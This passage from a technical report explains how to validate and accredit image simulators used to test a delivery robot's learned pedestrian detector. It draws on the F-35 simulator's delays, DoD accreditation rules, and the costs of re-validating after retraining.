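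The sensor model has to reproduce the random noise in a camera image. Each pixel counts electrons released by light, and that count varies randomly by about its square root. A bright pixel with 10,000 electrons varies by about 100, or 1%, while one in deep shade with 100 electrons varies by about 10, or 10%. A program that adds 1% noise everywhere is therefore about right in sunlight but adds far too little in deep shade. The camera's chip then removes some of the noise, sharpens edges and compresses the image, and its maker may keep the details secret. The company could buy the same chip and feed it simulated electron counts, or it could fit an approximation to photographs and accept the error.

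Tests that include the robot's own computer can't run faster than real time, and the driver has to render each image within a tenth of a second. At half a minute each, 30,000 runs take 250 hours on one test bench. Ten benches would cut that to 25 hours, but the company would have to buy ten robot computers and ten machines to render the images.

A simpler simulation may be enough to begin with. According to the guidebook, simulating the learned component alone may be less complex than simulating the whole system, although its inputs and outputs must still resemble those in the integrated system. The company could render still images and short sequences and run only the detector on them, without simulating the brakes or the planner or running in real time. If the images pass the comparisons with real ones, this would provide some evidence about detection in rare scenes, but it would not show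 whether the robot stops.

### Rights to the software

According to the guidebook, the government has to buy the rights to the system's actual software before a team can put it into a driver. The government also has to keep enough expertise, on staff or under contract, to use the software as it changes and to integrate it with the simulation.

The same problem arises for a company that buys its detector from a supplier. Permission to run the detector on a robot may not include permission to run 500 copies in a data centre. The supplier may deliver a locked package that accepts images only from a physical camera, or may refuse access to the intermediate features that some fidelity measures need. The delivery company should therefore ask for four things before it signs:

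- permission to run the detector on test computers
- a way to feed it simulated images
- access to its internal outputs and timing
- every later version on the same terms

It has much less bargaining power once its robots depend on the supplier.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed a large simulator project for the F-35 fighter aircraft for years. Its April 2022 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, explains that the simulator runs the aircraft's mission software together with models of other weapons and modern threats. The Pentagon needed the simulator for 64 test trials that it could not carry out in the open air.

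Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, originally ran the simulation work. In 2015 the F-35 programme office moved it to a government team and expected a finished simulator in 2017. Over the next six years the schedule slipped by nearly a year each year, according to the 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report from the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The team had underestimated the work needed to integrate and accredit such a complex simulator. It had to combine hardware with many software models, including "F-35 In-A-Box", Lockheed Martin's digital model of the aircraft, and then compare the result with flight-test data.

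According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021), the programme office concluded in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft and that testers could not use it again until engineers had fixed it. An independent review that ended in May 2021 found, GAO reports, that the technical requirements were achievable and that final testing could begin by August 2022, with a risk of delay if new deficiencies kept appearing. DOT&E adds that the reviewers wanted more money and people for the project.

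New deficiencies kept appearing. In December 2021 the simulator had 54 open deficiencies, and the programme had to fix 32 of them before the trials. Officials told GAO that checking the fixes might reveal more. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reports that six of the 32 still needed fixing in February 2023. It gives the example of a display that lost track of certain surface-to-air missiles under some conditions.

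GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) records that the programme completed verification, validation and accreditation in September 2023. The project had taken eight years instead of the planned two. The testers then ran all 64 trials within the same month. The simulator evidently did not have to be perfect to be accredited, since the 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* counts 65 remaining deficiencies against the requirements, which the programme planned to correct before and during later tests.

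Arguments over rights caused some of the delay. The government team started slowly because it disagreed with Lockheed Martin about how to proceed, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 JSE Delay Due To Dispute With Lockheed, DOD Says*. Disputes over intellectual property and software licences also contributed, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*. The two sides announced an agreement on the model of the aircraft's sensors only in 2024, after the trials were over, according to Overt Defense's *F-35 Joint Program Office and Lockheed Martin Resolve Joint Simulation Environment Data* (2024). The agreement allows the armed services to install the simulators at their own sites.

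The project's cost is harder to establish than the time it took. Carlson (2017), in *Lockheed Martin awarded contract for F-35 simulation software*, reports a $50.8 million addition to a contract for developing, integrating and supporting the models in Lockheed Martin's earlier simulation. This figure is a news agency's report of a single contract change and not an audited total for the simulator. GAO's auditors stressed an indirect cost risk, which was that the Pentagon kept buying aircraft while the testers waited and might have to refit those it had already bought if faults were found later. GAO estimated in 2022 that if the decision on full production came in 2023, the programme would have delivered 1,115 aircraft, about a third of the planned total, before finishing operational testing.

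This case shows how much a validated simulator can cost. It doesn't show how much machine learning adds to that cost, because the problems the auditors describe, with integration, deficiencies and agreement with flight data, can all occur with hand-written software.

The F-35 simulator is also an extreme case. In *Joint Simulation Environment*, a Navy briefing, Smith (2018) lists unprecedented demands for scale, fidelity and levels of validation, and attributes them to the simulator's use in scored operational tests. A pavement robot with one camera needs a much simpler simulator. But the F-35 team's estimate was wrong by a factor of four even though the team had flight-test data and a detailed model from the aircraft's maker.

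Less famous projects also have trouble with simulators. *Advance M&S in Acquisition T&E* (Cortes, Wong and colleagues, 2021) lists the maturity, availability and accreditation of simulation tools among the recurring themes in assessments of 60 defence programmes between 2016 and 2021. It recommends better training for test staff and a fuller catalogue of existing models, so programmes can reuse them instead of building new ones.

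### Drivers built from recordings

Modelling a street by hand takes a long time. A team can instead record the street with cameras and have a program reconstruct it. One widely used method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a large number of soft coloured blobs, often millions. Each blob has a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, the program goes through the blobs along the line of sight, nearest first, and adds up their colours:

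C = Σ c_i α_i Π_{j<i} (1 − α_j)

Here c_i is the colour of blob i and α_i is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front of blob i. The program draws the scene from the positions where the real camera stood, compares the result with the recorded images, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. After many rounds, it can draw the street from positions where no camera has been. An older method, the neural radiance field, stores colour and density in a neural network instead of blobs. With either method, developers can model pedestrians and vehicles separately so that testers can move them.

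The results can look very convincing because the surfaces come from real photographs. The method may therefore capture some fine detail an artist would leave out. But a perfect match with the recording doesn't guarantee that a new view is right.

Suppose a recorded pixel has a brightness of 0.5. The program could reproduce it with a solid grey surface of brightness 0.5, or with a half-transparent blob of brightness 0.2 in front of a solid wall of brightness 0.8, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Both versions look identical from where the camera stood. If the simulated robot moves half a metre sideways, the blob may no longer cover that part of the wall, which then appears with a brightness of 0.8, while the grey surface still appears with 0.5. Recordings from several positions usually show which version is right, but a single trip along a pavement leaves many such cases ambiguous.

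A closed-loop test makes this worse, because the robot leaves the recorded path whenever it reacts differently from the robot that made the recording. The images are least reliable when the robot swerves or stops late, which is also when the test is most interesting. The recording doesn't show the far side of a parked van, so the program has to leave a hole there or invent something. The lighting can also be wrong, because a pedestrian recorded at noon and moved into the shade may keep the noon light on her coat unless the developers have separated the coat's colour from the light that fell on it.

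### Drivers that generate video

A generative driver can simulate a street without a recording of it. Developers train a network on large amounts of video to predict the next images from the previous ones, the robot's latest action and usually a description of the scene, such as a map with boxes for pedestrians. Many such networks are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains. Testers can generate a rare scene, such as a child chasing a ball in sleet, without staging it.

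In an ordinary simulator, one record of the world determines both the image and the correct label. In many generative drivers, the only label available is the request given to the generator, which may not have followed it. Suppose the generator leaves out 2% of the pedestrians that testers request, and the detector misses 3% of those that are in the images. The test then reports a miss rate of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.9%, and about two-fifths of the apparent misses are pedestrians the generator left out. If the generator adds a pedestrian nobody requested, the test counts a correct detection as a false alarm. People can check the images, but that removes much of the advantage of automatic testing, and a generator trained on ordinary streets seems most likely to make these errors in rare scenes.

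Small mistakes can also persist or grow over a long run, because each new image depends on the previous ones. A van may change shape while a lamp post hides it, or a pedestrian who walks behind the post may not reappear. The robot's planner would treat either error as a real event.

Recent perception results give little reason to assume that generated images are good enough. In the 2026 experiment by Safaei and colleagues, even the best generator's images fell short of the researchers' earlier standard for agreement on the drivable area, and training generators to suit the perception models did not reliably help. However, the experiment used single images and did not involve controlling a vehicle, so its results are a poor guide to the best reconstructions or video models.

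### Validating a learned driver

The driver is now a learned component itself, with the same weaknesses as the detector it is supposed to test. Retraining the driver may change images that were fine before.

Testers often check a reconstruction by leaving out some frames of the recording and comparing them with the program's version. If they leave out every tenth frame, each missing view lies a few centimetres from two that the program has used, so the test is easy. The delivery company could run a harder test by pushing two cameras along the pavement side by side, a metre apart. It would build the street from the left camera's images, draw it from the right camera's position, and run the detector on the drawn and recorded versions. Because both cameras record at the same moment, the people, clouds and shadows match exactly. The simulated robot may stray from the recorded path up to the distance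 at which the detector's outputs begin to differ.

A good result for one street is weak evidence that the method will work on another. Each reconstruction comes from a separate training run, and a method that worked well on brick may fail on wet paving or glass shopfronts. The company has to test the procedure on a sample of streets and report how often it fails, much as it would for the detector.

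Similar training data can also hide errors. If the generator and the detector both learned from street videos with hardly any wheelchairs, the generator may draw wheelchairs badly or replace them with pushchairs. The detector will then rarely be tested on the objects it is worst at finding. Real images from another source, chosen to include wheelchairs, would reveal the problem.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

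Once a company has a driver that produces labelled images, it will be tempted to train the detector on them as well. The guidebook lists synthetic training data among the uses of simulation, but warns that developers must check whether the data contain the key features of the real environment, which will probably take live tests and expert review. If the same simulator also produces the test images, the detector can score very well despite the simulator's errors, because the training and test images share them.

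The earlier two-cue example shows how. Suppose the simulator happens to draw pedestrians with slightly sharper edges than lamp posts. In simulation, sharpness is then as informative as texture was in that example. On the real street, sharpness averages zero for both pedestrians and lamp posts and varies just as much.

| Detector | Accuracy in the simulator | Accuracy on the street |
| --- | --- | --- |
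| Trained in the simulator (shape + 8 × sharpness) | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| Trained on real images (shape only) | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A company that tested both detectors in this simulator would pick the wrong one by a wide margin. Yet the simulator measures the second detector perfectly, because that detector never learned to use sharpness. So a driver that is accurate enough for a component trained on real images may be useless for one trained on the driver's output. The cone experiment by Elmquist and colleagues fits this pattern, since only the detector trained on simulated images performed very differently on real ones. But training on real images does not always prevent problems. The small driving network that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested had learned only from real images and still failed in simulation.

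New simulated test streets don't help if the same program draws them, because their pedestrians will have the same sharp edges. The company needs real test images, or at least a simulator with separately made surfaces, lighting and camera model. Two products built on the same graphics engine may be less independent than they seem.

### Tuning the system to the simulator

Engineers can fit a system to a simulator without training on any simulated images, by trying many versions and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose the company has 20 versions of its robot software, whose real success rates vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The simulator's error also varies between versions, with a standard deviation of one point. If these variations are independent and roughly normal, the best-scoring version will appear about 2.6 points better than the average, but only half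 of that advantage will be real.

The company still gets a better robot than if it had chosen at random. But its estimate of the robot's success rate is 1.3 points too high, and running a million more simulated encounters won't correct it, because the error comes from the simulator, not chance. The company should therefore choose the version in simulation and estimate its success rate from live runs that it didn't use to make the choice.

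### A driver that arrives too late

According to GAO, the F-35 programme finished developing the aircraft's original capabilities in 2018, five years before the simulator was ready to test them. By then, a large upgrade of the aircraft's hardware and software was under way. Wider use of the simulator has also meant redesigning it. Colonel Matt Ryan, who heads the US Air Force's simulators division, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* that it was meant for one purpose in one place, and that the original design will probably not be sufficient for training pilots at many sites.

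Learned components can change much faster than aircraft. If the delivery company retrains its detector every three months and takes 18 months to build a driver, it will have retrained the detector six times by the time the driver is ready. The simulated streets and camera model may still be useful if the company hasn't also changed cameras, but the comparisons between the detector's responses to real and simulated images will be out of date.

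According to the guidebook, the simulation should develop step by step alongside the system, with testers and developers working closely together. The delivery company could start with one street, one kind of light and the detector alone, and use the result for a real decision within a few months. If the images prove unsuitable, the company loses a few months' work instead of 18 months'.

### What a driver is worth

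Suppose the company would need 1,000 live runs to estimate the robot's success rate precisely enough, and each run costs $5,000 (an invented price) because the company has to close a street and pay a crew and volunteers. The live programme would then cost $5 million. If simulated results reduce the number of live runs by a third, as in the earlier calculation, the company saves about $1.7 million. If the driver has no other use, it is worth building only if the total cost of building, validating and running it is no more than that.

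The cap depends on the size of the saving and the cost of a live run. A saving of a fifth would be worth $1 million, and a saving of a half $2.5 million. If a live run costs only $50, because the robot is making ordinary deliveries with an attendant beside it, a saving of a third is worth less than $17,000, which is too little to justify building a driver.

Validation can use up the whole saving. The company needs 381 matched pairs for its equivalence test, and that many extra live runs would cost $1.9 million. It can avoid this cost by recreating the 667 live runs it still has to make in the simulator and using them for validation too, as long as nobody has tuned the simulator to fit them.

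A driver is easier to justify if it serves several versions of the detector. Suppose it costs $3 million to build, and each version would otherwise need its own 1,000 live runs. How many versions it takes to recover the money depends on the cost of updating and re-validating the driver for each one.

| Cost of updating and re-validating, per version | Net saving per version | Versions needed to recover $3 million |
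| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.1 million | $1.57 million | 2 |
| $0.6 million | $1.07 million | 3 |
| $1.2 million | $0.47 million | 7 |
| $1.7 million | None | Never |

For a learned component, the number in the first column may be the most important in the plan and the hardest to predict. The expected savings can also fail to appear. The F-35 programme planned to fly fewer tests by relying more on Lockheed Martin's laboratories and simulations, but DOT&E wrote in its 2021 report that the plan had not succeeded, because those facilities could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the number and complexity of targets.

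A dedicated driver should be compared with the best cheaper method, not with having no simulation. If the company could add an error model to its old object-list simulator for $200,000 and save a fifth of the live runs, it would already have $1 million of the $1.7 million. Only the remaining $0.7 million could then justify the price of the dedicated driver.

Besides saving live runs, a dedicated driver may catch serious faults early. Suppose three in ten new versions have a fault that live tests would reveal only after 200 runs, at a cost of $1 million, and the driver would expose half of these faults beforehand. The driver would then save an average of $150,000 per version, provided it reproduces the kinds of fault that occur.

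For scenes that are too dangerous to stage, the driver's cost is better compared with the cost of leaving those scenes out of the approval than with the cost of live runs. Suppose the company is worried about children running out between parked cars, and could keep its robot away from schools at a cost of $400,000 a year in lost deliveries. A $3 million driver would take seven and a half years to pay for itself, even without upkeep. The company would also still need some real evidence about such scenes before it could trust the driver's results, for instance from pulling child-sized dummies into the robot's path.

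## Approving the simulator and knowing when approval lapses

Suppose the delivery company goes ahead with the image simulator and compares it with live runs, using camera detector 1.0. The safety board then has to decide what the company may conclude from a simulated run and how long that approval lasts. Deciding how long is difficult because the company plans to retrain the detector every three months.

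### What goes into the file

The US Department of Defense sets out its general rules for approving simulators in Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). The instruction requires every accreditation to have a record that identifies at least the simulator's version, its intended use, the acceptance criteria, the data and their dates, the checks and their results, the known limitations and risks, and who made the decision.

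The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), has further rules for simulators used in operational and live-fire tests. It also calls for a statement of a simulator's proper and improper uses. Testers must list the conditions they will vary and describe any they will leave out that could significantly affect the results.

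Neither list explicitly includes the version of the system under test. If the simulation runs the system's real software, a careful team may count the detector as part of the simulator and record its version anyway. But a team could also follow either list and produce a file that doesn't show which detector it used. For a learned component, the file should identify the exact weights (the parameter values that training produced), the code that prepares the images, and the software libraries, because a change to any of them can change the output.

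The company's file might look like this:

| Part of the file | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | Deciding whether the robot may begin supervised street trials |
| System under test | Detector 1.0, with a checksum that changes if anyone alters the weights; current planner; the robot's own processor |
| Simulator | Version 2.3, including its camera model and street scans |
| Conditions | Dry pavements, daylight except low sun, speeds up to 6 kilometres an hour |
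| Reference data | 381 live encounters and 300 street photographs, with dates, none used to build or tune the simulator |
| Results | Simulated success rate 1.3 percentage points above the live rate (90% interval from −0.4 to just under 3.0); different detections in 12 of 300 paired scenes |
| Untested | Low sun, rain, darkness, children running into the robot's path |
| Permitted conclusion | In these conditions, the average live success rate is within three percentage points of the simulated one |
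| Forbidden conclusions | Anything about deep shade alone, very rare failures, or another version of the detector |
| Expiry | After any change on an agreed list, and in any case after 12 months |

The file lists the forbidden conclusions so that later readers don't draw them. Six months later, a manager may remember only that the simulator "passed" and cite that as evidence that the robot is safe under trees. The file should state that only about 38 of the live encounters took place in deep shade.

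Manual 5000.102 also forbids validating a simulator with data that its makers used to create, fit or train it. If the company built its simulated streets from camera recordings, it can't use those recordings as reference data, even though they would probably give the best match.

According to the manual, a lack of live data for some conditions may prevent the simulator from being accredited for them. The manual suggests other ways to learn something from the simulator in those conditions, such as comparing it with a more detailed one or validating its parts and their connections separately. The company could use these methods to decide which low-sun recordings to make first, but low sun should stay on the untested list until it has made them.

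### Who prepares it and who signs

Under manual 5000.102, a simulation manager develops, checks and maintains the simulator. An operational test agency sets the acceptance criteria at the start and later decides whether to accredit the simulator, while separate organisations do this for live-fire tests. Because the manager checks their own simulator, independence comes mainly from the accrediting agency. The Pentagon's operational testing office also reviews the validation plan for programmes it oversees. Those programmes need accreditation before the simulated runs that officially count, unless the office grants a waiver.

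The delivery company can divide the work similarly. Its simulation team prepares the file. The safety board sets the tolerances before it receives any results, then signs or refuses. At least one board member should understand how the engineers trained the detector. A board that knows only about brakes and stopping distances might approve a simulator whose physics match very well without noticing that nobody compared the images.

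The Department of Defense similarly requires its test-planning teams to include experts in AI or autonomy. The requirement is in manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

### What the rules ask about learned components

Instruction 5000.61 applies to all simulators that support the Department's decisions, but it does not mention AI. It ties validation to the intended use, which a strict reader could argue covers everything a detector responds to. But a team that read it less strictly could compare braking distances and object positions, get good agreement, and believe it had complied.

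The other documents leave similar room for interpretation.

| Document | Status | Evidence it asks for | What it adds for learned components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction 5000.61 | Policy, effective September 2024 | Accuracy sufficient for the intended use | Nothing |
| Manual 5000.102 | Required procedures for operational and live-fire tests, effective December 2024 | Agreement with live data on outputs that testers choose and justify | No separate check |
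| Manual 5000.101 | Required procedures for AI-enabled systems, effective December 2024 | The same as the two documents above | A plan for testing and validation as developers train new versions |
| AI guidebook | Advice, February 2025 | Verification, validation and accreditation of every simulation used | A warning about features that people and conventional code ignore |
| Simulation guidebook | Advice, May 2025 | Comparison with live data on measures that testers choose | The choice of measures decides whether the evidence covers the component |

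Manual 5000.101 is the most useful of these on retraining. It requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train the models, and which tests, regression checks and validation follow, but it doesn't specify how many checks are enough. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still listed Instruction 5000.61 among the governing policies in September 2025. The Army's rules, however, have changed since the simulation guidebook, dated 7 May 2025, described them. A major revision of Army Regulation 5-11 updated the policy on verification, validation and accreditation on 16 May 2025, according to the US Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025). A project that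 hopes to rely on Army approval for a whole class of applications should therefore check the revised regulation.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives its number as 185. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria and must monitor vehicles in service. A draft guidance document discusses frameworks for judging whether a simulation is credible but adds no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

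How much such a rule requires for a learned component depends on what counts as evidence that the simulator is credible. Matching braking distances and sensor ranges would show only that the simulator is physically accurate. Comparing how the complete driving system behaves in simulation and on the road would also cover the network's response, but only in the scenarios tested.

### Checking old approvals when options are first compared

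Before a large US defence programme chooses a design, it compares the cost, schedule and performance of several options, some of which may use AI. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends that its office for developmental testing consider assessing, at this stage, whether every simulator that will train or test the AI options has been validated sufficiently. The recommendation explicitly includes simulators previously accredited for systems without AI.

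Assessing early whether a change requires re-validation lets a company include that cost when it compares options. Suppose replacing the laser scanner with a camera saves the delivery company $2,000 per robot. With 500 robots it saves $1 million, but at the earlier invented price of $5,000 a run, the 381 live runs cost $1.9 million. The company would need a fleet of about 950 robots for the savings to cover this first validation, even before counting the cost of the simulator and any retraining. If it had assumed that the old accreditation covered the camera, it would have discovered the validation cost only after choosing the camera.

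### How retraining can invalidate an unchanged simulator

An approval can become invalid even if nobody has changed the simulator. In the earlier example with two cues, the simulator without texture was accurate for a rule that used only shape. Suppose detector 1.0 also uses only shape.

The developers then retrain it on sharper photographs, and detector 1.1 learns to use texture as well. Its accuracy rises from 84.1% to 98.7% on the street but stays at 84.1% in the simulator, which now overstates the error rate about twelvefold. Because the simulated score hasn't changed, a team has to run the new detector on real images too to notice the problem.

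Testers can compare the old and new versions of hand-written code to see which encounters to concentrate on, but the same comparison for a retrained detector may show millions of slightly different numbers, with no indication of which features the detector has started or stopped using.

### A fixed set of paired scenes

The useful check that takes the least work is a *regression set*, a fixed collection of tests that engineers repeat after every change. For the camera detector, this could be the 300 paired scenes in the accreditation file. The company runs every new version of the detector on both halves of each pair and counts the pairs in which it detects different pedestrians. The scenes already exist, so each repeat takes only computing time.

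Detector 1.0 disagreed on 12 of the 300 pairs, or 4%. Suppose the company investigates any version that disagrees on 19 or more. If the true rate is still 4% and the pairs are independent, a version will reach that threshold by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 10%, the check will detect the change about 99% of the time, but if it has risen to 6%, only about 44% of the time. A regression set of this size therefore detects large changes reliably but often misses small ones.

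The company should compare each new version with the accredited detector, not with the previous version. Otherwise the disagreement could rise from 4% to 12% over four retrainings without any single increase exceeding two percentage points.

As with the other reference data, nobody should use the scenes to train the detector or tune the simulator. Manual 5000.101 has a similar rule for testing AI models, where an independent set of test data stays hidden from the developers and grows over time. The company could do the same by keeping its 300 scenes as a stable baseline, adding a second group each season, and reporting the results separately.

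The count can also stay the same while the reasons change, so engineers should follow up a suspicious evidence map with the image-editing test described earlier, even if the version passes.

### What should trigger a new check

Re-validation can be partial. The company can agree on its responses in advance, so nobody has to argue about them the week before a release.

| Change | What may be out of date | First response | When to do more |
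| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New weights, same kind of training data | The detector's response to simulated images | Regression set and a small sample of live runs | Full re-validation if either check fails |
| Training data from new places or conditions | The response, and the choice of scenes | Regression set plus new paired scenes from those places | Live runs there before extending the approval |
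| Simulated images added to the training data | Any comparison made with a detector trained on real images | New paired scenes and new live runs | Full re-validation if the simulator will support the same decision |
| Detector compressed or converted for another processor | Outputs and delays | Regression set and timing tests on the new processor | New live runs if outputs or delays change noticeably |
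| New camera or camera firmware | The camera model and the old photographs | New photographs and new simulated copies | Full re-validation if the detector's responses differ |
| Simulator update | The simulated half of every pair | Render the scenes again and rerun the accredited detector | New live comparison if motion, timing or detections change |
| Drift in live images | How well the reference data represent the street | Recent paired scenes from the affected streets | Restrict the approval until the new scenes pass |
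| New decision or wider conditions | The approval itself | New accreditation, reusing relevant evidence | Not applicable |

Training the detector on simulated images needs a stronger response than ordinary retraining, because the detector could learn to use a simulator quirk that the 300 scenes in the regression set might not contain.

Even a firmware update that looks trivial can invalidate both the simulator's approval and the regression set. If the new firmware sharpens edges more strongly, for example, the old photographs in the set no longer show what the detector will receive, so a detector that passes has been tested only for the camera as it was before the update.

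*Drift* is a change in the live input over time, or the resulting loss of performance. It may begin without anyone changing the robot or the simulator, for example when the city lays pale paving or people put on winter coats. According to the AI guidebook, developers usually detect drift by comparing recent inputs with the data they used for training and testing. This may require recording inputs and outputs that the system does not otherwise need, so the company should plan the recording before deploying the robots.

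To check whether the simulator's approval still holds, the company should also compare recent images with its reference photographs, for example by recording their average brightness, contrast and colour every day. A lasting change in these averages doesn't prove that the simulator has become inaccurate, but it is a reason to make new paired scenes. If a few pedestrians start wearing reflective coats, however, the averages will hardly change, even if the detector misses every coat. The 12-month limit in the file means that the company has to check the simulator again even when no alarm has gone off.

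### Can anyone afford this?

A reasonable objection is that nobody can re-validate a simulator every time developers retrain a network. At $5,000 a run, 381 new live runs after each of four retrainings a year would cost the delivery company $7.6 million annually. If a full study took four months, the company would have a newer detector before the study ended. A team that retrains every week couldn't keep up on any budget.

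This is a good argument against repeating everything, and Instruction 5000.61 says the effort should be balanced against the importance and risk of using the simulator's results. But old evidence doesn't become more relevant because new evidence is expensive. If the company can't afford to find out whether the simulator suits detector 1.1, it can still use the simulator to look for possible faults and confirm them with real recordings, but it can't present the simulated success rate as evidence that the robot is safe.

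The company may be able to afford a graded approach, in which it runs the regression set and makes 30 live runs after each retraining, and does the full study only if one of these checks fails. The live sample is too small to confirm that the simulator is accurate, but it can reveal a serious problem. If the company investigates whenever five or more of the 30 runs fail, it would catch a fall in the live success rate from 95% to 75% about 90% of the time. If the rate stayed at 95%, it would raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time.

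The 120 small-sample runs cost $600,000 a year. If one retraining in five leads to a full study, those studies add an average of $1.5 million, for a total of $2.1 million instead of $7.6 million. If four in five do, the total is about $6.7 million and most of the saving disappears. The saving therefore depends mainly on how often retraining changes the detector's response to simulated images. The Department's manuals contain no figure for this, and it probably differs a lot between components. The company can start to estimate it from its first few retrainings.

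Another reply is to retrain often but release rarely. The developers might train a new detector every week and send the safety board only the best one every six months. This halves the number of approvals in the example, but it can delay an improvement that people need. If detector 1.1 finds pushchairs that detector 1.0 misses, keeping 1.0 on the street for months may be more dangerous than releasing 1.1 with a weaker simulation case. The board could allow an early release at a lower speed with an attendant beside the robot. Manual 5000.101 calls for testers to support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems occur, and the company would need the same ability.

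Some teams might prefer to approve the training procedure instead of each detector, because most weekly retrainings involve few deliberate changes. They would train several detectors with the same code and the same kind of data, and check that the simulator suits all of them. However, if they test five detectors and all pass, up to 45% of future detectors could still fail, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 passes without a failure, and the result would hold only while the procedure and data stayed much the same. At four retrainings a year, the delivery company would need almost 15 years of releases, though it could train extra detectors just for the test and compare them on paired scenes.

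The company can also base fewer decisions on simulated images by using street recordings, or the object-list simulator with a refitted error model, wherever they are enough. Each retraining then puts fewer conclusions in doubt, and some testing can continue when a regression set fails.
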